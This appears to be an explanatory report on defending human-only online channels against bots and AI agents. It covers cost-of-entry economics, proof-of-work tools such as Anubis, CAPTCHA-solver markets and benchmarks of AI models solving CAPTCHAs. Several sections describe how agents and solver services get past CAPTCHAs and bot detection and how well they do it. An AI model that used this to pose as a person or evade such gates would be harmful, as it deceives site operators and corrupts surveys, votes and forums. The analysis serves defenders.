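# Raising costs or detecting machines: how to keep AI agents out of human-only online channels

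## What is a human-only channel, and what can guard it?

A human-only channel is an online service, or part of one, whose rules allow people but not automated participants. The rule often covers only one part of a site that is otherwise open to software. For example, a newspaper may let search-engine crawlers read its articles but allow only people to comment on them.

The most familiar human-only channel is a social network's sign-up page, where each new account should have a person behind it. In a paid survey, a research firm pays each respondent a small sum to give their own opinions once. An online vote gives each eligible person one ballot, and its result is worthless if someone can cast ten thousand. Something close to this happened in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from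 favouring some traffic over the rest. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of bot-generated comments at nearly 18 million. Anyone who tallies the comments for and against is treating the process as a vote, although it isn't formally one.

### Three aims behind "no bots"

A site owner who wants to keep bots out may have any of three goals. The simplest is to exclude software, so that only people act in the channel. Another is to limit how many identities one party controls, whether or not it uses software. The third, which is the main need in some channels, is accountability, meaning that a user who breaks the rules should face a lasting consequence, such as a ban that the user cannot evade by opening a new account.

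A survey fails if even one program answers it, because the firm paid for a person's opinion. A vote can allow some software. The count is still right if a program fills in the form for a voter who has told it whom to vote for. But one person who types in ten thousand ballots by hand makes the count wrong. A social network can accept automated accounts that are labeled, as long as it can ban abusers and keep them from returning.

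A filter that stopped every program and no person would still admit sockpuppets, which are accounts in the name of people who do not exist, whenever a human ran them. Adler and colleagues note that malicious actors have long paid people in low-wage countries to run many personas each. A strict limit of one account per person also has a gap, because it does not exclude software. Adler and colleagues concede that someone could give an AI agent a single verified dating profile and direct it to run a scam. They answer that one profile does less damage than many in parallel, and that the site can bar its owner afterwards. That is a fair defence of the limit, but it would be little help to a survey firm that needs its answers to come from people.

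Accountability can come without either of the other two. Some companies that run automated browsers now attach a cryptographic signature to each request, using a scheme called Web Bot Auth. A site can check that a request came from, say, OpenAI's or Amazon's platform, so it knows whom to block or complain to. But the visitor is still software, and the signature doesn't limit the number of accounts.

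Holding people accountable is harder, because it is in tension with keeping them anonymous. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for website owners, describes a trilemma in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), in which access to the web can have only two of three properties, being decentralised, anonymous or accountable. The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a visitor whom a site has blocked can return unrecognised. "Log in with" buttons add accountability but let a third party learn where the user goes. According to Cloudflare, no widely deployed system makes the same party both anonymous and accountable.

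The company concludes more broadly that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and that sites should care about how a visitor behaves instead of whether the visitor is human. This is persuasive for a shop or a news site, where the concerns are load, scraping and fraud, but much less so for a survey or a vote, where taking part requires being a person, or being only one person.

### Three families of defence

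Adler and colleagues list five kinds of tool used against automated deception: behavioural filters, economic barriers, detectors of AI-generated content, checks of documents or faces, and identifiers such as phone numbers. Content detectors matter least for controlling who enters a channel, since they examine posts rather than visitors. They also have no AI-generated text to detect when sockpuppet accounts only repost what real people wrote. The other four kinds fall into three groups, according to what a visitor has to supply.

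Economic friction is any requirement that users spend money, time, computation or a scarce resource to enter a channel or act in it. A site can charge a fee, or it can take a deposit on entry that it returns after good conduct and keeps after abuse. SMS verification requires the use of a phone number, to which the site texts a code that the user types in. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes Anubis, a tool that requires computation. Before a page loads, the visitor's browser must try inputs until it finds one whose hash, a fixed-length string computed from the input, begins with a set number of zeros.

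All these measures put a cost on each account, so an honest person pays once and someone who wants ten thousand accounts pays ten thousand times. Whether the extra accounts are worth buying depends on the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more account after the set-up costs, and on what that account can earn over its lifetime, from its creation until the platform removes it. Suppliers have emerged to lower the marginal cost, including the owners of SIM farms (equipment that holds many SIM cards and receives codes or sends messages in bulk). Adler and colleagues also object that payments fall hardest on people with low incomes and do too little against the most profitable kinds of abuse.

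Detection means inferring from behaviour, browser, network or account history whether a visitor is automated. A visitor's machine has to send some of the evidence, such as its IP address. Other evidence is optional, such as the line of text in which a browser gives its name and version. A script on the page can also record cursor paths, scrolling and typing rhythm. The detector combines this evidence into a score, and the site picks a cut-off for treating a visitor as automated. Cloudflare calls such information inherently imprecise, because the site does not control the visitor's machine. For example, an IP address that sends ten times as many requests as its neighbours may belong to one scraper, or to a privacy service used by many ordinary people. Any cut-off will wrongly flag some real people as automated, and the share of real people flagged is the detector's false-positive rate.

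Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account in the same system. It guards against Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many identities to pose as different people. An ordinary identity check can supply this evidence, but it also tells the site who the person is, which the site doesn't need to know. A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows its holder is a distinct person without revealing which person. In the design that Adler and colleagues propose, an issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one credential. The holder then uses a separate pseudonym at every website, and neither the issuer nor the sites can link these pseudonyms to each other. Software cannot simply enrol itself, because enrolment depends at some point on a physical event, such as showing up in person or having once done so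 to get a passport.

| Family | What it tests | Typical forms | Who can pass without belonging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic friction | Willingness to pay | Fees, deposits, phone numbers, puzzles, computation | Anyone whose expected gain exceeds the cost |
| Detection | Resemblance to a person | Risk scores, browser checks, account history | Software that behaves enough like a person |
| Proof of personhood | Being a distinct person | Personhood credentials, identity checks | Software using a real person's account |

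The CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for software, belongs to both friction and detection. Rijo describes its original premise as economic: a task that takes a person little effort but is expensive for a program raises costs for anyone who registers accounts at machine speed. The search engine AltaVista put distorted letters in front of a submission form in 1997, three years before researchers at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name. Since then, much of the testing has become invisible to users. Version 3 of Google's reCAPTCHA, released in 2018, shows no puzzle and returns a score between 0 and 1, for which most sites set the threshold at 0.5. The term now covers both tasks that take effort and judgements about whether a visitor resembles a human. When an attacker sends the puzzles to a solver service, a business that uses human workers, software or both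 to pass CAPTCHAs for paying customers, the test in effect becomes a small fee.

### What is different about an AI agent

A bot, in the broad sense, is any software that carries out tasks online. Older bots follow a script that specifies which box takes the email address and where the button is, so if the site rearranges the form, the script breaks until somebody repairs it. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. It reads the page, works out what the form is for, and tries something else if the first attempt fails. It can do this in an ordinary browser, so the browser's technical traces may be genuine. But Cloudflare describes some assistants that fetch a page's raw data and never display it, which makes them easier to tell from a person.

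Both changes affect detection. Rearranging a page was an easy way to break scripts, but an agent can still use the rearranged page. In 2024, Adler and colleagues expected that systems looking for odd behaviour would catch agents at first, but that agents might later learn to imitate real users convincingly.

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and normally pays its costs. In *The age of agents*, Lee separates crawlers, which do one repetitive job for the company that owns them, from agents that act for an individual user, such as one asked to book the best deal on a round-trip flight to New York next month. An operator may send one agent on one errand or run thousands, each with its own account and invented persona.

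An agent running one person's errand can look identical to one of hundreds run by the same operator, since each sends a modest number of requests from an ordinary-looking browser. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets for someone and that person booking them by hand. This seems right for ticket sales, because one buyer still makes one purchase, but a tout who runs five hundred such assistants buys up the tickets. A limit on tickets per person would stop the tout and still allow the single purchase, while a detector that blocked all automation would stop both. In a paid survey, even a single agent does harm, because a respondent who sends it to answer the questions and collect the payment hasn't given the firm the human answers it paid for.

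### How much traffic is automated

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bots had passed human traffic online for the first time. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) gives the split as 57.5% automated and 42.5% human. In September Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) again put the automated share above half and named AI agents as its fastest-growing part. Cloudflare sells tools for managing and charging bots, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But it also sees an unusually large share of web traffic, since more than 20% of the web sits behind its network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

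The 57.5% is a share of requests for HTML pages, the text documents at the core of web pages. A person's browser also fetches many images, scripts and fonts, which many crawlers skip. Counting every type of content therefore lowers the automated share. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare's data to put it at about 35% for the third quarter of 2026. Requests are also not the same as visitors. An AI researcher quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* says that one question to a research agent can set off some 20 searches.

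"For the first time" is doubtful too. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare reported that bots other than AI bots made half of all HTML requests at the start of that year, seven percentage points more than humans did. On 2 December 2025 the human share was 47%, which leaves 53% for automation of all kinds. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the French security company Thales dates the crossover to 2023. Prince himself called the data "a bit messy". But automated requests are clearly now a very large share of page loads, whichever firm counts them.

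None of these numbers measures agents that pose as people. Many bots don't pretend to be human. Weiss and colleagues found that among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 served to collect training material for AI models. The counting method is a more serious problem. According to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*, every request gets a score from 1 to 99, and those below 30 count as bots and the others as human. Lee reports that Cloudflare's own remote browser, which agents use and which openly signs its requests, always scores 1. An agent that imitates a person well enough scores 30 or more, so Cloudflare includes it in the human 42.5%.

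Growth rates have the same problem. Osmonbekov cites the security firm HUMAN, which saw traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rise by 7,851% in a year. Yet crawlers gathering training data still made up 67.5% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN recorded, so agents accounted for at most a third. HUMAN, too, could count only the agents it recognised. The owner of a survey or forum would want to know what share of its responses or accounts came from software, which traffic totals don't measure. One automated sign-up that produces a working account may matter more to a forum than a million page loads by a crawler.

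## When does a higher cost of entry keep attackers out?

A cost of entry deters an attacker when one more account costs more than it will bring in. Suppose an account earns the attacker a value v per day and lasts for L days, its account lifetime. It then earns v × L in all. Each attempt to open an account costs c and succeeds with probability s, so an attacker who gets through one time in four makes four attempts, on average, for each working account. The cost per account is therefore c / s, and another account pays as long as

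**v × L > c / s**

The right-hand side is the marginal cost of an account, so it excludes set-up costs, although these may deter someone from starting. A 2010 study of CAPTCHA-solving markets evaluated CAPTCHAs in much the same way, by what they cost an attacker.

Suppose a spammer earns 5 cents a day from the links each forum account posts. Moderators remove an account after ten days on average, so it earns about 50 cents. Each sign-up attempt costs 10 cents and half succeed, so an account costs 20 cents on average, leaving a profit of 30 cents. The table shows how much each factor must change, with the others held fixed, to eliminate that profit.

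| Change | Earnings per account (v × L) | Cost per account (c / s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5¢ × 10 days = 50¢ | 10¢ / 0.5 = 20¢ | 30¢ |
| Attempts cost more | 50¢ | 25¢ / 0.5 = 50¢ | 0 |
| Fewer attempts succeed | 50¢ | 10¢ / 0.2 = 50¢ | 0 |
| Accounts last four days | 5¢ × 4 days = 20¢ | 20¢ | 0 |
| Accounts earn less per day | 2¢ × 10 days = 20¢ | 20¢ | 0 |

Cutting an account's lifetime from ten days to four has the same effect as raising the price of an attempt from 10 cents to 25, because both are changes by a factor of 2.5. Smaller changes multiply, so the spammer also breaks even if attempts cost 15 cents and accounts last six days.

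Honest newcomers also face the higher entry cost, and more of them fail a harder test. Quicker removal affects them only if moderators remove them by mistake, so it is usually the better place to start. But the model assumes that an account earns at a steady rate. A spammer who can post everything in the first hour loses nothing if removal comes after four days instead of ten.

### Daily limits and repeated charges

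Email providers faced this problem in the early 2000s, when spammers opened free accounts in bulk. In *Stopping Outgoing Spam*, Goodman and Rounthwaite (2004), at Microsoft, calculated what a sign-up test cost a spammer per message. They assumed that each recipient complains with probability p and that the provider closes an account at the first complaint. An account then sends 1/p messages on average, so a sign-up cost of C comes to C × p per message. They estimated that a CAPTCHA cost at most 2 cents and that one message in 1,000 drew a complaint, which gives a cost of at most 0.002 cents per message. Even the cheapest spammers they knew of could make a profit, since they charged clients 0.0025 cents per message, and prices of 0.01 cents or more were common.

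Their analysis also explains why a limit on messages per day does so little. Halving the limit halves v, but complaints then arrive half as fast and the account lasts about twice as long, so the total it sends, v × L, hardly changes. The limit does reduce what an account sends while a complaint is waiting for attention, and it forces the spammer to run more accounts at once, which may strain a small operation. Making it easier to complain works better, because if twice as many recipients complain, an account sends half as much before it closes.

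A sign-up charge also gets cheaper per message the longer an account lasts. Charging for every message would avoid this, but it would annoy everybody. Goodman and Rounthwaite proposed a compromise in which users pass a test for every 100 messages until they have sent 1,000, after which sending is free. With their figures of 2 cents per test and one complaint per 1,000 messages, this costs a spammer about 0.013 cents per message. Testing indefinitely would raise this to 0.021 cents. The compromise keeps most of that cost because about 63% of spam accounts draw a complaint before they reach the free stage. An honest user who sends 10,000 messages pays only 0.002 cents per message.

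A site can also charge a daily fee, r. The condition then becomes (v − r) × L > c / s, and once r exceeds v, every account loses money, however long it survives. In the forum example, a fee of 3 cents a day is enough to bring the spammer to break-even. It costs a member who stays for a year almost $11, whereas a one-off charge of 25 cents would have the same effect on the spammer. Because a recurring fee is expensive for long-term members, it makes most sense where fake accounts last a long time. A deposit avoids some of this expense, since honest users lose only the use of the money until it is returned.

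Some attackers gain nothing from a single account. Someone trying to swing an online vote, for example, needs enough false ballots to cover the margin, and any smaller number is worthless. *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* uses a critical value for such goals. The attack is worthwhile only if the value of the goal divided by the cost of one identity exceeds that critical value. If the margin is 2,000 votes and winning is worth $1,000, an identity must cost at least 50 cents to deter the attack. Shortening account lifetimes helps little here, because a false ballot has to survive only until the count.

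The cost per account may also fall as an attacker adds accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) show in *Scarcity Is Not Enough* that tying influence to a scarce resource does not by itself make the cost of influence rise in proportion to the amount. That depends on the kind of resource, particularly whether one party can spread it over many identities or pool it with others. For instance, a computer that has done the work for one account can then do it for the next.

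### The range in which a flat charge works

To keep attackers out without driving honest people away, a flat charge must be higher than an account's value to the attacker and lower than its value to an honest user. The forum spammer will pay up to s × v × L, or 25 cents, per attempt. A charge of 30 cents stops the spammer and does no harm if every member the forum wants would pay it.

But someone who has come to correct one mistake in one thread may leave rather than pay 20 cents or go to trouble that feels equivalent. In that case no flat charge will work, because any charge high enough to deter the spammer will also deter this visitor.

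Honest people don't necessarily value a channel more than its abusers do. A spammer sells access to a forum's readers, while a visitor who posts a correction does it for other people's benefit. Honest users also differ in what they can afford, so the poorest of them limit how high the cost can go, while an agent with a wealthy operator can outbid most people. Attackers may also pay less than honest users to meet the same requirement, because an attacker who needs thousands of something will look for a cheap supply.

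A site can lower the minimum charge needed to keep abusers out by removing them sooner. If the spammer's forum accounts last only four days, the most the spammer will pay per attempt drops from 25 cents to 10, so a charge of 15 cents keeps the spammer out and still admits the visitor.

### Proof-of-work against spam

Requiring senders to spend computing time once seemed able to deter bulk mail without burdening ordinary users, because most people's computers sit idle for much of the day, while a bulk sender needs all the capacity it can get. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that senders compute a moderately hard function before their mail gets through. One suggested function was finding a square root modulo a prime, which takes some work, but the recipient can easily check the answer by squaring it.

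Adam Back independently invented a similar scheme, Hashcash, in 1997. The sender's computer makes a string from the recipient's address, the time and a number, and keeps changing the number until the string's hash begins with enough zeros. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work, but checking still takes a single hash. The address and time prevent the sender from using one solution for many recipients or storing up solutions. Such schemes are called proof-of-work. Goodman and Rounthwaite priced a one-minute puzzle at about 0.2 cents, assuming a computer that costs $1,000 a year to buy and run.

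Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter spammers. They estimated that a spammer's PC cost at most $1 a day in hardware, electricity and connection, and that the spammer would want another $1 a day in profit from each machine. Clients were paying about 0.005 cents per message, but they had once paid 0.1 cents, and sellers of fake medicines or mortgage leads could afford to do so again. At that price, a machine would earn the $2 by sending 2,000 messages a day. A puzzle that took 43.2 seconds per message would limit a machine running day and night to that number.

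They estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding the mailing lists they exempted. The limit of 2,000 is 33 times as high. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even puzzles designed to reduce differences in speed left a fourfold gap between fast and slow machines, so the true margin was about eightfold.

Spammers could also hijack other people's computers instead of buying their own. If they had a million of these machines, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would require puzzles that take 346 seconds each, which would limit each machine to 250 messages a day. The margin would then shrink to about four.

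That would still be enough if everybody sent an average amount of email. Laurie and Clayton checked one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Although 93.5% of senders sent fewer than 60 messages, between 0.62% and 1.56% sent more than the daily margins allowed. Many people turn on their computer shortly before sending email, so they can't spread the work over 24 hours. With hourly limits, the scheme would have hindered 5% or 13% of legitimate senders, depending on the limit. Every puzzle hard enough to stop spammers was too hard for many customers.

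The economic half of this argument depends heavily on the price of 0.1 cents. At the price spammers were actually getting, a 2.2-second puzzle would have been enough, and few honest senders would have noticed it. The argument from hijacked machines doesn't depend on the price and is the stronger of the two. According to a commentary on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines had made proof-of-work unusable for email.

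Most of the replies dropped the idea of requiring the same work from every sender. Adam Back objected that the calculation ignored CAMRAM, a system that required work only for the first contact between strangers. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that he and Clayton had wanted to test proof-of-work on its own, and that it could not be a complete solution. Back was already using Hashcash to help good mail get past spam filters, rather than as a condition of delivery. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, wanted to require work only for messages that a filter already suspected. Camp and Liu tied the puzzle to a machine's reputation, arguing that a machine that suddenly starts sending mail is sending spam more than 95% of the time.

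These repairs are sensible, but they all rely on something other than the puzzle to separate honest senders from spammers. In a 2018 mailing-list discussion called *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton wrote that the point of the paper was that proof-of-work could not identify the good senders.

### Proof-of-work against AI crawlers

Crawlers that collect text for AI companies have brought the idea back. A March 2025 summary on Slashdot cites a report that some open-source software projects get as much as 97% of their traffic from such bots. Many of these projects have installed Anubis, the tool that makes a visitor's browser search for a hash with leading zeros. The Anubis challenge page gives the same reasoning as Hashcash: one visitor won't notice the extra work, but it adds up for a mass scraper.

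At its default setting, Anubis requires very little computation from an attacker. A browser needs an average of 2^16 hashes, or about 65,000, to solve a puzzle, according to Ormandy's *Anubis* (2025). A virtual machine from Google's free tier computes about two million hashes a second, so it can solve one in about a thirtieth of a second, and the solution is valid for a week. Ormandy assumed that 11,508 sites used Anubis, one for each star on the project's GitHub page. The free machine could get a week's access to all of them in about six minutes.

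Yet Anubis has helped. When GNOME, which develops a desktop for Linux, moved its code site to a commercial service, it said that Anubis had given good results. In an interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Xe Iaso, who wrote the tool, explained that most scrapers get stuck on the challenge page because they don't run JavaScript, the code that web pages execute in the browser. Almost any barrier would stop them, though Iaso had at first thought that the computation was keeping them out. Other scrapers use a full browser but don't save cookies, the small files that record a solved puzzle, so they have to solve a new one for every page. But at the speed Ormandy measured, solving a million puzzles takes less than nine hours.

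In the profit condition, Anubis works by reducing s, which is zero for a crawler that can't run the script, while leaving c near zero. This is even clearer in a later version. OSnews' *Anubis, tool to stop “AI” crawler abuse, gains non-JavaScript option* reports that it can replace the computation with Meta Refresh, a standard instruction that makes a browser reload the page.

A barrier of this kind lasts until crawler developers bother to deal with it. In August 2025, moelf's Hacker News post *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges* linked to a report of this from the code-hosting site Codeberg. Iaso's *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* (2026) has since announced an optional puzzle that needs a lot of memory as well as processing, which reduces the advantage of graphics chips. Researchers had tried the same remedy for email by 2004. It narrows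 the gap between fast and slow machines, but it doesn't separate people from bots, because both have machines of each sort.

The puzzle has sometimes been harder on honest visitors than on crawlers. Slashdot mentions phone users who waited up to two minutes for it to finish. An early version also shut out owners of the Pixel 8 Pro. The phone has nine processor cores, the script divided that number by two, and the server rejected the fractional answers that resulted.

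*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), a study of how to recognise web agents, concludes that proof-of-work should complement stronger methods such as fingerprinting, which identifies a visitor's software by its technical traits. Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode already combines the two by serving puzzles only to traffic that looks suspicious, much as Gardner-Stephen wanted to do with email. On a sign-up page, Anubis would hardly hinder an AI agent that uses an ordinary browser, because the browser runs the script and keeps the cookie as it does for a person.

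### Puzzles that cost an agent tokens

If hashing costs too little to keep agents out, a site could require work that costs their operators more. Every agent runs on a language model, and its operator pays for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model generates. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, designed puzzles that force a model to generate a great many tokens.

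Kumar and colleagues first set out the properties a good gate should have. Puzzles must take few resources to produce and check but many to solve, and the site must be able to make billions of different ones. Search engines, specialised solving software and low-paid workers should offer no shortcut, and checking an answer should not expose the server to attack. The site must also be able to adjust the difficulty, and agents that handle only text must be able to take part. Kumar and colleagues reject ordinary proof-of-work because attackers with graphics chips or hijacked machines can solve it cheaply. They reject CAPTCHAs because existing tools get past them and many depend on images.

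In their own puzzle, the first letters of the answers to several clues spell a hidden word. The clues come from various fields of knowledge. In an easy example, the hidden word is "isles", and the first two of the five clues are the ancient epic about the siege of Troy (*Iliad*) and the layering of social classes (stratification). Harder puzzles have longer words and more obscure clues. A language model writes the puzzles in advance, so when a visitor arrives, the server only has to pick some and compare the answers with a stored list.

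OpenAI's o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to produce a puzzle from the hardest set. DeepSeek R1 used 46,000 to solve one, the most of any model. Kumar and colleagues report the ratio of solving tokens to producing tokens as 9.2. The ratio averaged 6.4 for models that, like R1, reason at length before they answer, and 5.2 for models that answer directly.

The ratio matters to a site under a denial-of-service attack, where the attacker succeeds by giving the server more work than it can handle. It has little bearing on fake accounts, because the profit condition compares the attacker's earnings with the attacker's cost, not the site's. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 46,000 tokens cost 4.6 cents. The forum spammer, who already spends 10 cents per attempt, could solve three such puzzles each time and still make money.

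Kumar and colleagues also tested the gate on people and agents. Ten people tried it without help from a language model. Two got in without the internet, after an average of 11 and a half minutes, and six got in after 11 minutes when they could search online. An agent that operated a browser succeeded in all ten attempts with either of two OpenAI models, taking 2 minutes 35 seconds with o3-mini and 4 minutes 50 seconds with o3. Agents that contacted the server directly also succeeded every time, in 30 seconds or less.

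Ten people are too few to estimate the human success rate precisely, but the gap is so wide that agents almost certainly find the gate easier than people do. Its designers see this as an advantage, because they wanted to slow agents down, not exclude them, and an attacker can't hire cheap labour to solve puzzles that people struggle with. People without an agent are supposed to enter another way, for example by logging in.

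A human-only channel needs a gate that admits people and blocks agents. On a forum's sign-up page, this gate would have blocked four of the ten people, even with a search engine, and admitted every agent. It would slow the agents, but at 2 minutes 35 seconds per gate, a single browser could still open more than 500 accounts a day, and an operator can run many browsers at once.

Other researchers now use language puzzles to admit agents on purpose. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) presents a test for services that welcome agents but want to keep out simple scripts, which can submit junk at almost no cost. The test fills a long passage with randomly chosen names and facts and asks a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the challenges correctly, using 1,647 tokens on average. At the same assumed price, those tokens cost less than a fifth of a cent, roughly what Goodman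 and Rounthwaite's one-minute hashing puzzle cost in 2004.

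## What have the markets for solving CAPTCHAs shown?

Solver services sell CAPTCHA solutions by the thousand, so anyone can look up what CAPTCHAs cost an attacker. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought solutions from eight services, took jobs on the sites where two of those services found their workers, and interviewed the owner of a successful service, whom they call Mr. E.

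When a customer's registration program reaches a CAPTCHA, it sends the image to a CAPTCHA-solving service. The service shows the image to a worker, who types the answer, and the program enters it on the page. In one case the customer paid $2 per 1,000 solutions and the worker got $1. The service earns the difference by connecting buyers and workers who would otherwise have trouble finding each other. It can also replace the worker with software, and the customer may notice only that answers arrive faster.

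Mr. E said that half his revenue was profit and about a tenth went to servers and bandwidth. The rest went to workers and to partners, mainly the makers of bulk-registration and spamming software, who brought in most of his revenue. He had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them generated 75% of the traffic.

### What the services sold in 2010

In 2006, an advertisement for a full-time CAPTCHA solver drew bids of about $10 per 1,000 solutions. Typical pay per 1,000 had dropped to $1.50 by mid-2008 and $0.75 by 2010, when some workers earned $0.50. Customers usually paid $2 per 1,000 in 2010, and the cheapest services charged $1. Reading distorted letters takes no training, so recruiters had moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. One service told its workers that it was losing business to cheaper rivals, and soon afterwards cut their pay from $1 to $0.75.

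For about four months, Motoyama and colleagues sent a CAPTCHA to every service every five minutes, using 26 types from popular websites. Seven of the eight services got 86–89% of their answers right. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three quarters arrived within 20. More expensive services were not reliably more accurate. The two that charged $1 per 1,000 got 88% and 87% right, one that charged $20 got 89%, and one that charged $6.50 got 80%. These rates are approximate because the researchers treated the services' most common answer as correct. When they checked about 1,000 images by hand, this method failed for about 7% of those they could read.

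The researchers also sent bursts of requests to measure each service's capacity. The largest solved at least 27 CAPTCHAs a second without reaching its limit, so it must have had 400 to 500 people working at that moment. The researchers estimated that the whole industry could solve around a million a day.

When the researchers worked for the services, they sent each CAPTCHA they received back to the same service as paying customers and submitted the answer it returned, instead of solving it themselves. Over 82 days they saw more than 53,000 CAPTCHAs, and Microsoft's were the most common on both job sites. One site published the earnings of its 100 best-paid workers. Their average monthly earnings fell from $106 at the start of December 2009 to $47 a month later, after the site cut its bonuses. To find out where workers lived, the researchers submitted images that asked for the current time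 in 14 languages. Of the 1,583 usable answers, 78% matched the time zone that covers China.

This workforce adapted quickly. In December 2009, Microsoft introduced a CAPTCHA that required users to tell cats from dogs in photographs. Five weeks later, without anyone needing to write a program to solve it, one service was selling solutions for $4 per 1,000, twice its usual price. The service got only 46.5% right, with a median time of 39 seconds.

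### Why people beat software

Motoyama and colleagues calculated when a service would save money by replacing its workers with software. Suppose a solver for a new type of CAPTCHA costs $10,000 to write and gets 30% right. Workers cost $0.50 per 1,000 solutions, so $10,000 would buy 20 million solutions from them. The software would have to make about 67 million attempts (20 million / 0.3) to produce that many correct answers, and it would start saving money only after that.

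A program that took over every CAPTCHA-solving job in the industry would still have needed about three weeks to produce 20 million correct answers, and any one type of CAPTCHA made up only part of the demand. Sites could change their puzzles almost as fast. In mid-December 2009 a blog reported a program that solved reCAPTCHA, and by late January reCAPTCHA had switched to a version the program couldn't solve. In 2008 a $540 spamming program could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of four major forum packages, but by 2010 it could solve only one, and its developer had connected it to human solver services.

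CAPTCHAs give the defender the easier job, which in most security contests belongs to the attacker. The site produces new puzzles and the attacker has to work out how to read them, whereas a virus writer can keep producing variants that the defender has to recognise. A poor solver also lowers the site's overall pass rate, so the site can guess that software is at work and switch to another puzzle. Mr. E had tried automated solving and called it "a big waste of time". Motoyama and colleagues concluded that careful defenders had largely won against software, but that a technological breakthrough could reverse this.

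### What general-purpose models can solve

AI models that understand images and instructions have removed much of the defenders' advantage. An attacker no longer has to spend $10,000 on each new type of puzzle, because a model can read the instructions and try to solve it. AI companies have already paid to develop that ability for other purposes.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten families of puzzle, including sliding a piece into place, clicking icons in order and restoring scrambled tiles. Each model operated the page itself and could see the result of each action. On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%. All three scored 100% on distorted text, the kind of puzzle that the workers in Motoyama's study were paid to solve. Clicking icons in order was much harder, and the best score was 55.5%. When Song and colleagues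 made five of the families more difficult, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell to 62% and GPT-5.4's to 37%.

Scores fell further when the test also checked how a model had reached its answer, for example whether its dragging and clicking fitted the task. On the eight families that had such checks, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 88% to 23.8% and GPT-5.4 from 65.8% to 26.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 45%. Song and colleagues wrote the checks themselves and did not try to reproduce a commercial bot detector, so the drop on a real site could be quite different. Still, the result suggests that a correct answer is now weak evidence that the user is human.

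Newer models have already recovered much of this loss. In October, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported results on nine HLL families with the process checks switched on. With one existing agent framework, GPT-5.4 passed 11.1% of the tests and GPT-5.5, released about a month later, passed 66.7%. Claude Opus rose from 38.9% in version 4.6 to 61.1% in version 4.8. The set-up differs from HLL's own, so these scores are best compared with each other. In 2010 an attacker would have had to commission a new solver to get this improvement, but an attacker could now get it by switching to a newer model.

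*TuringSpace* (2026), a CAPTCHA-style benchmark from November, tests newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its materials include a standard reply for Claude models that stop to ask before solving a puzzle. An agent may therefore fail a CAPTCHA that it could solve, but this depends on how its developer trained it, so a site can't rely on such failures.

Training can make a small model much better at solving CAPTCHAs. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 50,000 puzzles of 20 types and trained a model with nine billion parameters, small enough to be cheap to run. Its score rose from 11.4% to 71.7%, slightly above Gemini 3.5 Flash at 69.2% and well above GPT-5.4 at 49.4%. The two people who took the same test averaged 94.1%. Most of the trained model's shortfall came from a few types of puzzle. It beat the people at spotting unusual images, but on a task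 that required selecting the right patches of a picture, the people scored 73.5% and no model scored above 12.5%. In *CaptchaAgent*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise found that agents still had trouble with exact counting, precise geometry and steps in a fixed order.

A site can still defeat a specialised solver of this kind by switching to puzzles it wasn't trained on. Zhang's trained model scored only 20% on a separate collection of puzzles modelled on those of real websites. A new puzzle works against general-purpose models only until a better model comes out, which has lately taken months.

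### Solver services in 2026

CAPTCHA-solving services are still in business. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, with list prices from $0.10 to $5.00 per 1,000 solutions. The researchers protected their own web pages with four widely used products and ran 100 trials of each service on each test it supported. A trial counted as a success only if the product's own verification system accepted the result.

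The four products test visitors in different ways. reCAPTCHA v2 shows a grid of images when its checks on a visitor are inconclusive. hCaptcha shows visual puzzles, which Ousat and colleagues used at an easy and a hard level. Cloudflare's Turnstile examines the browser in the background. reCAPTCHA v3 scores the whole visit and never shows a puzzle.

| Test | Services that offered it | Success rate | Median time |
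|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2, checkbox | 7 of 7 | 100% | 49 seconds |
| Turnstile, checkbox | 6 of 7 | 100% | 14 seconds |
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 of 7 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% | 93 seconds |
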